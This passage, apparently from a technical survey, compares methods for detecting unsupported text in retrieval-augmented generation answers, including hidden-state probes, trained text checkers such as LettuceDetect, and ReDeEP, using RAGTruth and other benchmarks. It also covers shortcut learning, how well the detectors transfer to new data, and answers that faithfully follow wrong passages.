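Accept-or-Repair's support test is a text checker, but its word matching works only for short answers and single sentences. Longer answers need a checker that can handle paraphrase. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained small models to judge whether a document supports a claim. Its training examples, built with GPT-4, contained realistic errors to teach the models to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. The best model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The model gives a single score to each text it checks.

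*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, an encoder model that doesn't generate text, on RAGTruth's human labels. Given the passage, question and answer, the model classifies each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. The highest token score can serve as a score for the whole answer. A newer version, presented in *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), is a language model with 2 billion parameters that writes out the unsupported spans.

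A third option is to ask a general language model whether any part of the answer lacks support, and to use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score. This method needs no training examples, but its scores depend on the wording of the prompt.

### A probe on a separate reader

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared all three kinds of checker with a probe on an observer's hidden states. Their probe works as follows:

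1. The observer reads the passages, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating anything.
2. The method takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer near the middle of the observer and averages them.
3. It puts each number of the average on a common scale and uses PCA to reduce the list to 512 numbers.
4. Logistic regression turns these into the probability that the answer contains unsupported text.

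They trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and left the observer unchanged. The test set has 2,700 other answers by six generators, divided equally among question answering, news summaries and data-to-text (turning structured records into prose). Human annotators found unsupported text in 34.9% of these test answers. F1 in the table below measures how well a detector flags bad answers, whereas the earlier F1 measured shared words. The formula is the same, but P is now the share of flagged answers that are bad, and R is the share of bad answers that are flagged.

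| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Asking Qwen2.5-3B | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large averaged with probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.924 | 0.820 |

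The probe's design affects its performance considerably. In a preliminary test with the 14B observer, averaging the answer's tokens at a middle layer gave an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.736 at the final layer and 0.703 for the second-to-last token alone. The last token before the answer gave 0.522, as expected, since the observer hadn't yet read the answer. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, the probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly (0.9995) but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, worked about as well as the reduction.

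MiniCheck's score probably reflects how Rathmayr and colleagues used it more than how well text checking works. They gave it whole answers, but it was built to check claims. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.874 for MiniCheck on single sentences from RAGTruth answers.

LettuceDetect is the better baseline because it was trained on the same human labels as the probe. Kovács and Recski worked on both projects, so they presumably ran it properly. The probe on the 14B observer scores 0.030 higher than LettuceDetect-large (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.045). Most of the lead comes from summaries, where the probe scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. They are about level on question answering (0.858 and 0.855), and LettuceDetect is ahead on data-to-text (0.897 against 0.880). Probes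 on smaller observers do worse on summaries, scoring as low as 0.770.

The probe is worse than LettuceDetect at flagging answers, with an F1 of 0.763 against 0.792. Changing the probe's threshold wouldn't close the gap, because the best threshold for this test set would raise its F1 by at most 0.006. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about one in ten of which contained unsupported text, the probe's F1 fell to 0.40.

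A weighted average of the two scores beats either one alone, so the detectors must make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights (0.45 for LettuceDetect and 0.55 for the probe) on the test data. This barely affected the AUROC, but F1 falls from 0.820 to 0.804 with equal weights. Averaging LettuceDetect with a second trained text checker might also have helped, but they didn't try it.

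They also tested the probes on HaluEval, another collection of faithful and unfaithful answers, without retraining them. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The probe's advantage on summaries may therefore depend on the kind of summary.

Reading text and reading hidden states also differ less than the table suggests. LettuceDetect is itself a transformer that classifies tokens from its own hidden states. The practical difference is that training LettuceDetect adjusted all 396 million of its parameters, whereas training the probe fits only a small classifier and leaves a much larger model unchanged. That model's larger size may explain the probe's lead. The 2-billion-parameter detector from *Beyond Document Grounding*, which gives its verdict as text, has an F1 of 0.818 on RAGTruth, well above the probe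 on a model seven times its size and about equal to the combined score.

### Why asking the observer worked badly

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. These verdicts had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, while probes on the same four models scored 0.879 to 0.894. Both methods use the same text and one pass through the same model, so the hidden states allowed better detection than the stated verdicts.

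Part of the difference comes from training. The probe learned from 15,090 examples what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, but the observers were given only one untuned prompt. Qwen2.5-3B almost never answered "Yes". Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing, and reversing its verdicts would have given 0.582. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might raise their judge scores, which they call a lower bound.

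In another experiment, they trained probes on whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, with no passage in the prompt, and tested them on RAGTruth. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe scored 0.662, compared with 0.728 for asking the same model outright. On Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 0.642 and 0.661. These probes also differed from the main ones in ways other than their labels, including the use of a compressed version of the observer. Even so, the results suggest that a probe has to learn from its labels which judgment the test requires, and doesn't simply uncover one that the model has already made.

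Stated verdicts also vary with how researchers obtain them. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, one team reports an AUROC of 0.850 for this method and another reports 0.754. The smallest gap that Rathmayr and colleagues found between a probe and a single prompt, 0.166, is therefore weak evidence about what better prompting could achieve. A fairer test would fine-tune the observer to state its verdict, using the same labels as the probe.

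None of this shows that a generator's hidden states indicate when its own answer is unfaithful. The observers didn't write the answers, and their hidden states would be the same if a person had written the same text. Researchers would have to run the same probe on the generator's own states and on those of an equally capable observer to find out what access to the generator adds. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't do this, although four of RAGTruth's six generators have public weights.

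### Reading the generator itself

Other detectors do read the generator. RAGLens, which Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the hidden state of each answer token as a list of features. It keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, selects the features that best predict the human labels, and adds up their effects:

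log odds of an unfaithful answer = constant + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + ... + f_K(z_K)

Each z is a feature's highest value, and each f is a curve that RAGLens learns for that feature. RAGLens adds the features' effects together, so a user can see which features raised the risk and at which words. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the passage gives no age. Another responds to words taken from the passage and lowers the risk.

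Xiong and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step about whether an answer was faithful. Llama-2-7B's verdicts on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.484, compared with 0.881 for RAGLens on the same model, and the researchers conclude that models "know more than they tell". RAGLens was trained on labelled examples, while the model gave its verdicts without any, so the objection to the observer comparison applies here too. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because RAGLens trained on RAGTruth still scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a set of summaries with other labels, where the model's verdicts scored 0.574. When trained on AggreFact and tested on RAGTruth, RAGLens scored only 0.533.

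Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid labels altogether. For each token of the answer they compute

risk = ½ × memory use − ½ × passage use

and average it over the answer. Passage use is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when random documents replace the retrieved ones. The measure treats tokens with similar meanings as close together, so a shift from "large" to "big" counts for little. To measure memory use, LUMINA converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last one. If the model's preferred token becomes likely only in late layers, LUMINA assumes that the layers have been adding knowledge from memory.

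That assumption may be wrong, because attention heads in the same layers can also add information from the passage. Yeh and colleagues did find that the memory score is higher when a model answers without documents. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, LUMINA's AUROC was between 0.915 and 0.990 for three models. For Llama-2-7B, however, an uncertainty measure that needs only token probabilities scored 0.910, compared with 0.915 for LUMINA.

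RAGTruth allows a rough comparison between reading the generator and reading something else. These are AUROCs on answers written by two Llama 2 models:

| Detector | What it reads | Trained on labels | Llama-2-7B's answers | Llama-2-13B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | text | yes | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| Grounding Probe | observer (Qwen2.5-14B) | yes | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| RAGLens | generator | yes | 0.841 | 0.896 |
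| LUMINA | generator | no | 0.765 | 0.857 |

The observer does at least as well as the generator here. The figures come from three papers with different training procedures, and Qwen2.5-14B is a newer model than the two that RAGLens reads, so they don't prove that a generator's own states are no better. But they offer no sign of a large advantage. (Rathmayr and colleagues describe LUMINA's 0.857 as its score on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and claim no improvement over it. In Yeh and colleagues' results it is the score for Llama-2-13B, which their own probe beats by 0.059.)

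Experiments that swap the model a detector reads suggest the same conclusion. Yeh and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B detected errors in Llama-3-8B's answers about as well as Llama-3-8B did, or better. On Mistral-7B's answers, Wu and colleagues' detector, SynCheck, had an average AUROC of 0.867 when it read Mistral-7B's signals and 0.855 when it read Llama-2-7B's. Most of the difference came from data-to-text generation.

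RAGTruth's labels record only whether the passage supports the answer. A model can write a supported claim from memory, so even if a generator's hidden states do show where a claim came from, detecting this would improve a detector's score on RAGTruth little. Zhou and colleagues took faithfulness to mean that the model used the passage, and testing for that would require different labels.

### Results by level of access

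*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors under one procedure, which avoids many of the differences in evaluation between papers. The next table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth questions for detectors that use only text (black-box), token probabilities (gray-box) or internal signals (white-box).

| Generator | Black-box average | Gray-box average | White-box average | Best black-box | Best gray-box | Best white-box |
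|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

On average, access to internal signals makes almost no difference, but the best white-box detector scores 0.07 to 0.09 higher than the best gray-box one on every model. Li and colleagues conclude that more access can improve the best results but doesn't guarantee better detection. The best white-box method varies by model. MIND leads on both Qwen models, while SAPLMA and PRISM lead on one Llama model each. A method chosen for its results on one model might therefore lose much of its advantage on another. PRISM, for example, scores 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.60 on Qwen3-8B.

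These results don't establish whether hidden states reveal more than the text. All three leading white-box methods train a classifier, whereas the best black-box and gray-box methods need no training, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of reading hidden states from the benefit of training. The black-box group also contains no trained checker such as MiniCheck or LettuceDetect. Its strongest member on RAGTruth, a version of SelfCheckGPT, compares several answers from the same model with each other rather than with the passage, so it would miss a memorized error that the model repeats every time.

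### Locating unsupported words

In a long answer, a user often needs to know which words are unsupported. CORTEX, from Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, applies the idea behind contrastive decoding to hidden states. An open model reads the same answer with and without the passage. This model is an observer, so CORTEX also works on answers from closed models. If h_i is the hidden state of the answer's token i at the last layer, CORTEX computes

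Δh_i = h_i(with passage) − h_i(without passage)

c_i = Δh_i − sum of a_ij × Δh_j over all earlier answer tokens j

where a_ij is the attention weight that token i gives to token j. The idea is that the passage should change the states of supported words more, or more consistently, than those of invented words. But a later word may depend on the passage only through earlier words of the answer, and its own state may then change little. The c_i term gives the classifier information about these indirect effects. A small neural network turns Δh_i and c_i into a score for each token, and a smoothing step adjusts the scores on the assumption that neighboring tokens usually have the same label.

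Furumai and colleagues report average precision, which summarizes what share of flagged tokens are truly unsupported as the detector flags more. With Qwen3-8B as the observer, CORTEX scored 0.59 on RAGTruth's question-answering part, while RAGLens, which they adapted to label tokens, scored 0.46. Little of this lead comes from comparing the two hidden states, since Δh_i alone scored 0.47. Adding c_i raised the score to 0.53, and smoothing accounted for the rest. Smoothing would work with any detector that scores tokens, including one that reads only text.

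For whole answers, CORTEX and RAGLens perform about equally on RAGTruth. Across three observers, CORTEX has AUROCs of 0.891 to 0.908 and RAGLens has 0.881 to 0.901. Furumai and colleagues tested only methods that use a model's probabilities or internal signals, so they left out LettuceDetect, the natural text-only comparison, which was trained on the same word-level labels.

### Using detectors to improve answers

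A detector can also help correct the answers it flags. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B feedback from RAGLens on 450 of its own RAGTruth answers and asked it to revise them. Feedback on the whole answer reduced the share with unsupported content from 37.8% to 36.4%, according to GPT-4o. Pointing out the suspicious words reduced it to 34.2%. On a sample of 45 answers, human annotators saw a larger drop, from 71.1% to 55.6%. The comparison doesn't include revisions without feedback or with feedback from a text checker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required RAGLens.

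SynCheck checks each sentence as the model writes it. Wu and colleagues combine four kinds of signal:

- the probabilities of the sentence's tokens
- the model's uncertainty, including one measure taken from hidden states in the middle layers
- the change in token probabilities when the passage is removed
- a score from AlignScore, a text checker that compares the sentence with the passage

A small classifier turns these signals into a faithfulness score. Across six tasks, SynCheck's average AUROC was 0.831 for Llama-2-7B and 0.867 for Mistral-7B. AlignScore alone reached 0.799 and 0.844, and MiniCheck 0.803 and 0.837. The other signals therefore add 0.02 to 0.03 to the AUROC of a text checker alone. When Wu and colleagues removed each kind of signal in turn, removing AlignScore lowered performance most, followed by the comparison with and without the passage. That comparison needs only token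 probabilities, so hidden states probably contribute little to SynCheck.

Their decoding method uses the score to choose which sentences to keep. The model writes normally until a sentence scores below 0.7. The method then discards that sentence, samples several alternatives, rejects those below 0.85, and continues from the best two. For Llama-2-7B, this raised the average share of supported claims from 60.7% to 69.7%, while CAD lowered it to 54.9%, mainly because of poor results on biographies. The answers also became less informative, with the number of claims falling from 9.8 to 6.3. Shorter answers don't explain the whole gain, because the method still outperformed ordinary decoding and CAD when Wu and colleagues cut all answers to the same number of sentences.

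## Do internal signals hold on new data?

Researchers trained and tested most of the detectors in the previous section on RAGTruth. A company that installs one will run it on different documents and questions, and often on a different model, so it needs to know whether the signal will still work. Much of the debate concerns a detector called ReDeEP.

### How ReDeEP scores an answer

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines copying heads, which are attention heads that tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. The paper proposes that a RAG model writes unsupported text when it loses the information these heads took from the passage and its later feed-forward layers add too much from knowledge stored in their weights. ReDeEP measures both effects for every token of the answer.

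For each copying head, it takes the 10% of passage tokens with the largest attention weights, averages their last-layer hidden states, and compares the average with the answer token's own state:

context use = cosine similarity(answer token's state, average state of those passage tokens)

For each feed-forward layer, it converts the hidden states just before and just after the layer into next-token probabilities, and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how far the layer moved them:

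memory use = JSD(probabilities before the layer, probabilities after it)

The token's risk combines the two:

risk = α × (sum of memory use over chosen layers) − β × (sum of context use over chosen heads)

The answer's score is the average over its tokens. In an invented example with one head, one layer and both weights at 1, an answer token with a context use of 0.8 and a memory use of 0.1 has a risk of −0.7. If the model instead writes 1922, with a context use of 0.4 and a memory use of 0.3, the risk rises to −0.1.

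Sun and colleagues found some causal evidence for the account. In one test, they replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads in Llama-2-7B with random ones. In another, they multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. When the model wrote unsupported text, GPT-4o judged that the heads were attending to the relevant part of the passage in 77.5% of cases, which suggests that models more often lose the right information than fail to find it.

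On RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.733 when scoring tokens and 0.746 when scoring chunks of text. Both scores were higher than those of every rival detector in the paper.

### A rule that looks only at the task

Models make far more errors on data-to-text, one of RAGTruth's three tasks, than on the other two. Its prompts give a business's details as JSON, a structured format. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers contain unsupported text, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

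They therefore tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. The rule does not use the answer's text, yet its AUROC was 0.712.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model writes ten data-to-text answers, eight of them unsupported, and answers ten questions, two of them with unsupported text. That makes ten bad answers and ten good ones, or 100 pairs. The AUROC counts a tie as half:

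| Bad answer from | Good answer from | Pairs | The rule's order | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data-to-text | question answering | 64 | right | 64 |
| data-to-text | data-to-text | 16 | tie | 8 |
| question answering | question answering | 16 | tie | 8 |
| question answering | data-to-text | 4 | wrong | 0 |

The credits add up to 80, so the AUROC is 0.80. Within either task, the rule gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

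The real test set works the same way. Dubanowska and colleagues' precision figures imply that 123 of Llama-2-7B's 150 data-to-text answers were bad, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. Counting pairs as above gives 0.712, which matches their figure exactly.

A detector could still reach 0.733 honestly, so the more telling evidence is how ReDeEP does within each task. These are the AUROCs from Dubanowska and colleagues' own run of the token version:

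| Model | Task rule, all tasks | ReDeEP, all tasks | ReDeEP, data-to-text | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.708 | 0.753 | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the task rule scores 0.728 for Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B's data-to-text answers, ReDeEP does worse than guessing. Only about 27% of the pairs in the pooled score compare two answers from the same task, and the table implies that ReDeEP orders 55% of those correctly. It orders about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly, while the task rule gets 79% of them, counting ties as half correct. Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill on this model therefore comes from telling the tasks apart.

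Hidden states make it easy to recognize which task an example comes from. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer to recognize the JSON task, and it ranked every JSON example above every other example (an AUROC of 1.0).

The rule is also a baseline for the previous section's pooled scores. LUMINA's AUROCs on answers by the two Llama-2 models are only about 0.05 higher than the rule's.

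### What happens on another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained plain logistic-regression probes. On Llama-2-7B, these beat ReDeEP within every task, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69. But the probe trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.514 on SQuAD, compared with 0.686 for a probe trained on SQuAD itself. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth was no better, at 0.448.

Some of this collapse may come from how the AUROC was computed. For logistic regression, the reported AUROC nearly always equals the average recall of the two classes, as it would if it were computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. A probe that still ranks answers well but flags almost all of them, because its threshold no longer fits, would then score about 0.5. The problem would then be partly calibration, which a few labelled examples could fix. Calibration can't explain the whole collapse, because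 SAPLMA, a small neural network whose scores don't show this pattern, reached only 0.552 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth.

ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but its users must choose its attention heads, layers and weights. For Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues used three heads and 30 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth, and one head and one layer on Dolly, a dataset of summarization, question answering and information extraction. Dubanowska and colleagues tested each dataset with the other's settings. ReDeEP's AUROC fell from 0.622 to 0.501 on Dolly and from 0.754 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. One would expect the smaller drop on RAGTruth if the score there depends mostly on recognizing tasks.

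An earlier dataset had already raised the same doubt. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, wrote questions about facts that reached Wikipedia after February 22, 2024, too late for the models to have learned them in training. Half the prompts contained the relevant passage and half an unrelated one. Small neural networks that read the model's internal activity detected unsupported sentences with 60–66% accuracy for Llama-2-7B and 67–75% for Mistral-7B, on test sets balanced so that guessing gives 50%. Ridder and Schilling then exchanged datasets:

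| Generator | Trained and tested on HalluRAG | Trained on HalluRAG, tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60–66% | 50–53% | 50–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 67–75% | 55–57% | 58–64% |

The ranges cover four kinds of internal signal. The classifiers for Mistral kept some of their predictive ability on new data, while those for Llama kept almost none. Ridder and Schilling suspect overfitting and note that HalluRAG has only 1,080 prompts for each model setup.

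### Older warnings about probes

These results are consistent with Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022), which cautions that the model may not use what a probe detects, and that the probe may have found something that only correlates with the property in the data. A probe for unsupported text that has learned to recognize JSON is a clear example of the second problem.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) gave another example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. SAPLMA's classifier was meant to recognize true statements. As Dubanowska and colleagues recount, its accuracy fell to chance on test sentences with negations, so it may have learned something like "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann also found that another method, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, had picked out negation itself.

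A sentence and its negation can be used to test a probe for conflicts between a text and the model's memory. "Ireland gained its independence in 1922" agrees with the model's memory, and "Ireland did not gain its independence in 1922" contradicts it. The probe should flag only the second sentence. A probe that instead responds to unlikely pairings of names and dates would give both sentences the same result.

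### Simpler probes

Elaborate detectors may overfit where simpler ones would not. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, make a good case for simplicity. Their models read pre-written factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets. Logistic regression on the hidden states, with a penalty on large weights, had an average AUROC of 0.952, and a neural network did no better. Much of the signal lay along a single direction, computed like a steering vector by subtracting the average state for factual answers from the average for hallucinated ones. Position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, AUROC fell to 0.499.

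But the direction differs between datasets. The average cosine similarity between the datasets' directions was about 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular. For Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and moved to another averaged 0.703, even after adapting to 500 examples from the new dataset, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the new dataset. A penalty on large weights keeps a probe from memorizing individual examples but doesn't stop it from learning a quirk of the whole dataset, because one direction is enough to encode that quirk.

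Lee, Seo and Lim think the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. As evidence, they split one dataset, TruthfulQA, by subject and found that the two halves had similar directions (a cosine of 0.85). But the directions could also be similar because the probes relied on TruthfulQA's format and style, which both halves share.

A small pilot in the same paper is more worrying for RAG. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction derived from ready-made TruthfulQA answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to the same dataset. The main change was who wrote the answers. A RAG detector has to judge a model's own writing, so high scores on ready-made answers are weak evidence of how well it will do.

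### Reporting each task separately

Scoring detectors separately on each task removes the shortcut in Dubanowska and colleagues' rule, which is recognizing the task, and some detectors still do well. The probe that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on an observer model scored at least 0.838 within every RAGTruth task, far above ReDeEP, so task recognition can't explain its result.

Those scores don't correct for a second imbalance, the difference in error rates between RAGTruth's six generators. Dubanowska and colleagues list the rates for each. On data-to-text, annotators found unsupported text in 26% of GPT-3.5's answers and 28% of GPT-4's, but in 84–95% of those by the four open models. If the test set has similar rates, flagging every answer by an open model would give an AUROC of about 0.82 on data-to-text, 0.69 on questions and 0.68 on summaries.

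The data-to-text scores of the observer's probe (0.880) and LettuceDetect (0.897) are both calculated on pooled responses from all six generators. Models have recognizable styles, so either detector could have scored higher by picking up on which model wrote a response. Separate scores for each generator within each task would show how much this helped.

### Narrower targets

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend replacing "hallucination" as a single target with more specific ones, such as whether the model knows the entity in a question, or whether it is drawing on the passage or on memory. The conflict probes described in earlier sections fit this advice. ProbeRAG's probe kept most of its accuracy on other datasets, although it may be detecting false statements instead of conflicts.

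HalluRAG allows a partial test. Ridder and Schilling trained separate classifiers for questions that are answerable from the passage and questions that are not. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose from 60–66% to 75–78% on answerable questions and 82–87% on unanswerable ones. For Mistral-7B, accuracy reached almost 100% on unanswerable questions but did not improve on answerable ones.

The result on unanswerable questions is less impressive than it looks because the only correct response is to decline. As Ridder and Schilling point out, the classifier mainly has to detect whether the model said "I don't know". Checking the response text against a list of common refusals might work too. Anyone using the two classifiers would also need to know beforehand whether the passage answers the question, which is often the main difficulty.

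### Evidence of transfer from 2026

The most encouraging recent result is also from Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes, trained on RAGTruth, transferred well to HaluEval's question answering. Dubanowska and colleagues' probes failed to transfer even from RAGTruth's questions to SQuAD's. Two design differences could matter. Dubanowska and colleagues read only the last token and trained on one model's answers, while Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over all the answer's tokens and trained on six models' answers.

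In other results, internal signals hold up less well on new data. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, predicted wrong answers to questions asked without passages. They trained on two of three question sets and tested on the third, with questions ranging across trivia, school mathematics and medicine. Linear probes scored 0.51 to 0.57. Their method, which adds a few learned vectors to the prompt before reading the hidden state, scored 0.52 to 0.63.

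Detector performance dropped less when the generator changed than when the data changed. On trivia questions, detectors trained on one model's answers also worked on another's, and the largest model was usually the best detector, whichever model had written the answer. This agrees with the finding that an observer model can do as well at detection as the generator.

Lee, Seo and Lim also mention DRIFT, a 2026 method whose developers report that it generalizes across datasets when models write their own answers. Steering directions have also transferred between tasks with some success, but this shows only that steering still changes the answer, not that a detector would still detect errors.

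Given these results, a probe may or may not work on new documents. Transfer seems to be better between similar tasks and with broader training data. A user with a few hundred labelled answers from their own system can test whether a probe works there.

### Whether external methods pass the same test

Any method fitted to a dataset can pick up that dataset's quirks. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's labels and reads the prompt, so it can use the JSON there just as a probe can. Training with rewards has the same weakness. For example, CANOE helped much more on ConFiQA, whose questions resemble its training data, than on SQuAD with conflicts.

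Checkers that simply prompt a language model have no training set to overfit. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on two datasets, which is the nearest thing to a direct test. The text checkers below are ChainPoll, RAGAS, Trulens and RefCheck, most of which prompt GPT-4o-mini to compare the answer with the passage. The trained probes are SEP, SAPLMA and ITI. The AUROCs for both groups are averages:

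| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | Dolly, Llama-2-7B | Dolly, Llama-2-13B | Dolly, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text checkers | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Trained probes | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| ReDeEP, chunk version | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Task rule | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

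On RAGTruth, the probes score higher than the text checkers, but the probes' averages are no higher than the task rule's. On Dolly, the text checkers score higher, and the probes fall toward chance. We would expect this pattern if the probes had learned to recognize tasks while the text checkers were comparing answers with passages.

The Dolly results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the recall figures imply only about 40 to 60 bad answers per model, which makes the scores imprecise. It is also unclear whether the probes were trained on RAGTruth or on Dolly itself. If they were trained on RAGTruth, the drop in scores shows a failure to transfer, but if they were trained on Dolly, it may just reflect too few training examples.

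ReDeEP did best on Dolly, the dataset used to choose its settings. Its chunk version also relies partly on comparing text. It uses attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the passage, then uses a separate text encoder to measure how similar the two are.

A fairer comparison would be to train LettuceDetect and a probe on the same RAGTruth answers and run both, unchanged, on several other human-labeled collections. If both lost accuracy, the problem would be the training data, but if only the probe did, that would count against reading hidden states.

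### Controls for a probe study

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any new detector with a naive rule and a linear probe, and testing it on a dataset that played no part in training or tuning. They also ask for tests of logical consistency and for detectors that locate the unsupported words. The failures above suggest a fuller list:

- Simple rules based on the task, the generator, the answer's length and whether the model declined. Lee, Seo and Lim checked length, which gave AUROCs of at most 0.61 on their datasets.
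- Separate scores for each combination of task and generator.
- A text classifier trained on the same examples and labels. If it does as well, the study has no evidence that hidden states add anything.
- A split that keeps all answers to the same question, and all uses of the same passage, on one side.
- Training on random labels. A score above chance on held-out data would reveal a leak between training and test. This can't catch a shortcut like the task rule, because random labels have no connection to the task.
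- At least one new dataset with the same definition of an error, with the layer, settings and threshold fixed beforehand. The AUROC should come from the probe's continuous scores, with accuracy at the fixed threshold alongside it, to separate poor ranking from poor calibration.
- Answers that the model wrote itself.
- Pairs in which the answer stays the same and only the passage changes.

The last of these takes little work because NQ-Swap already supplies an original and an edited passage for each question. The answer "1922" is faithful to one passage about Ireland and unfaithful to the other. The task, writer, style and length are identical, so a probe whose classification changes must be responding to the passage. It might be detecting only the edit rather than comparing the passage with the answer. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with "1971", for which the correct classifications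 are reversed.

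## When the retrieved passage is wrong

In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) notes that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. A detector that flags unsupported text would therefore probably have accepted both answers.

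NQ-Swap, ConFiQA and FaithEval would also mark such answers correct, because they count the passage's false statement as the right answer. A developer who picks the method that scores best on these tests therefore gets one that readily overrides the model's memory. This does no harm when the passages are right, but web search often returns unhelpful passages. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions, and roughly 70% of the passages didn't directly contain the true answer. On 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the passages conflicted. The passages were right in 52.6% of these conflicts and the model's memory in 47.4%, so always following the passage would have done little better than choosing at random.

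Real errors may also be more persuasive than the ones in tests. A swapped name often makes a passage look implausible, but Xie and colleagues found that models follow fluent false passages 96% of the time (cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026).

Pham Van and Tran measured the harm with GRACE, a set of questions paired with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of links between entities. Each question has one version with the right facts and one in which the crucial link leads to a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. With the right facts, AdaCAD scored 66.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and ordinary decoding scored 55.7. No method scored higher than AdaCAD. With the wrong facts, on questions that the model could answer from memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, CAD 47.9%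 and ordinary decoding 19.9%. All three were right only 11 to 13% of the time. Ordinary decoding mostly declined to answer, and the contrast used in CAD and AdaCAD turned many of those refusals into errors.

### An outdated passage

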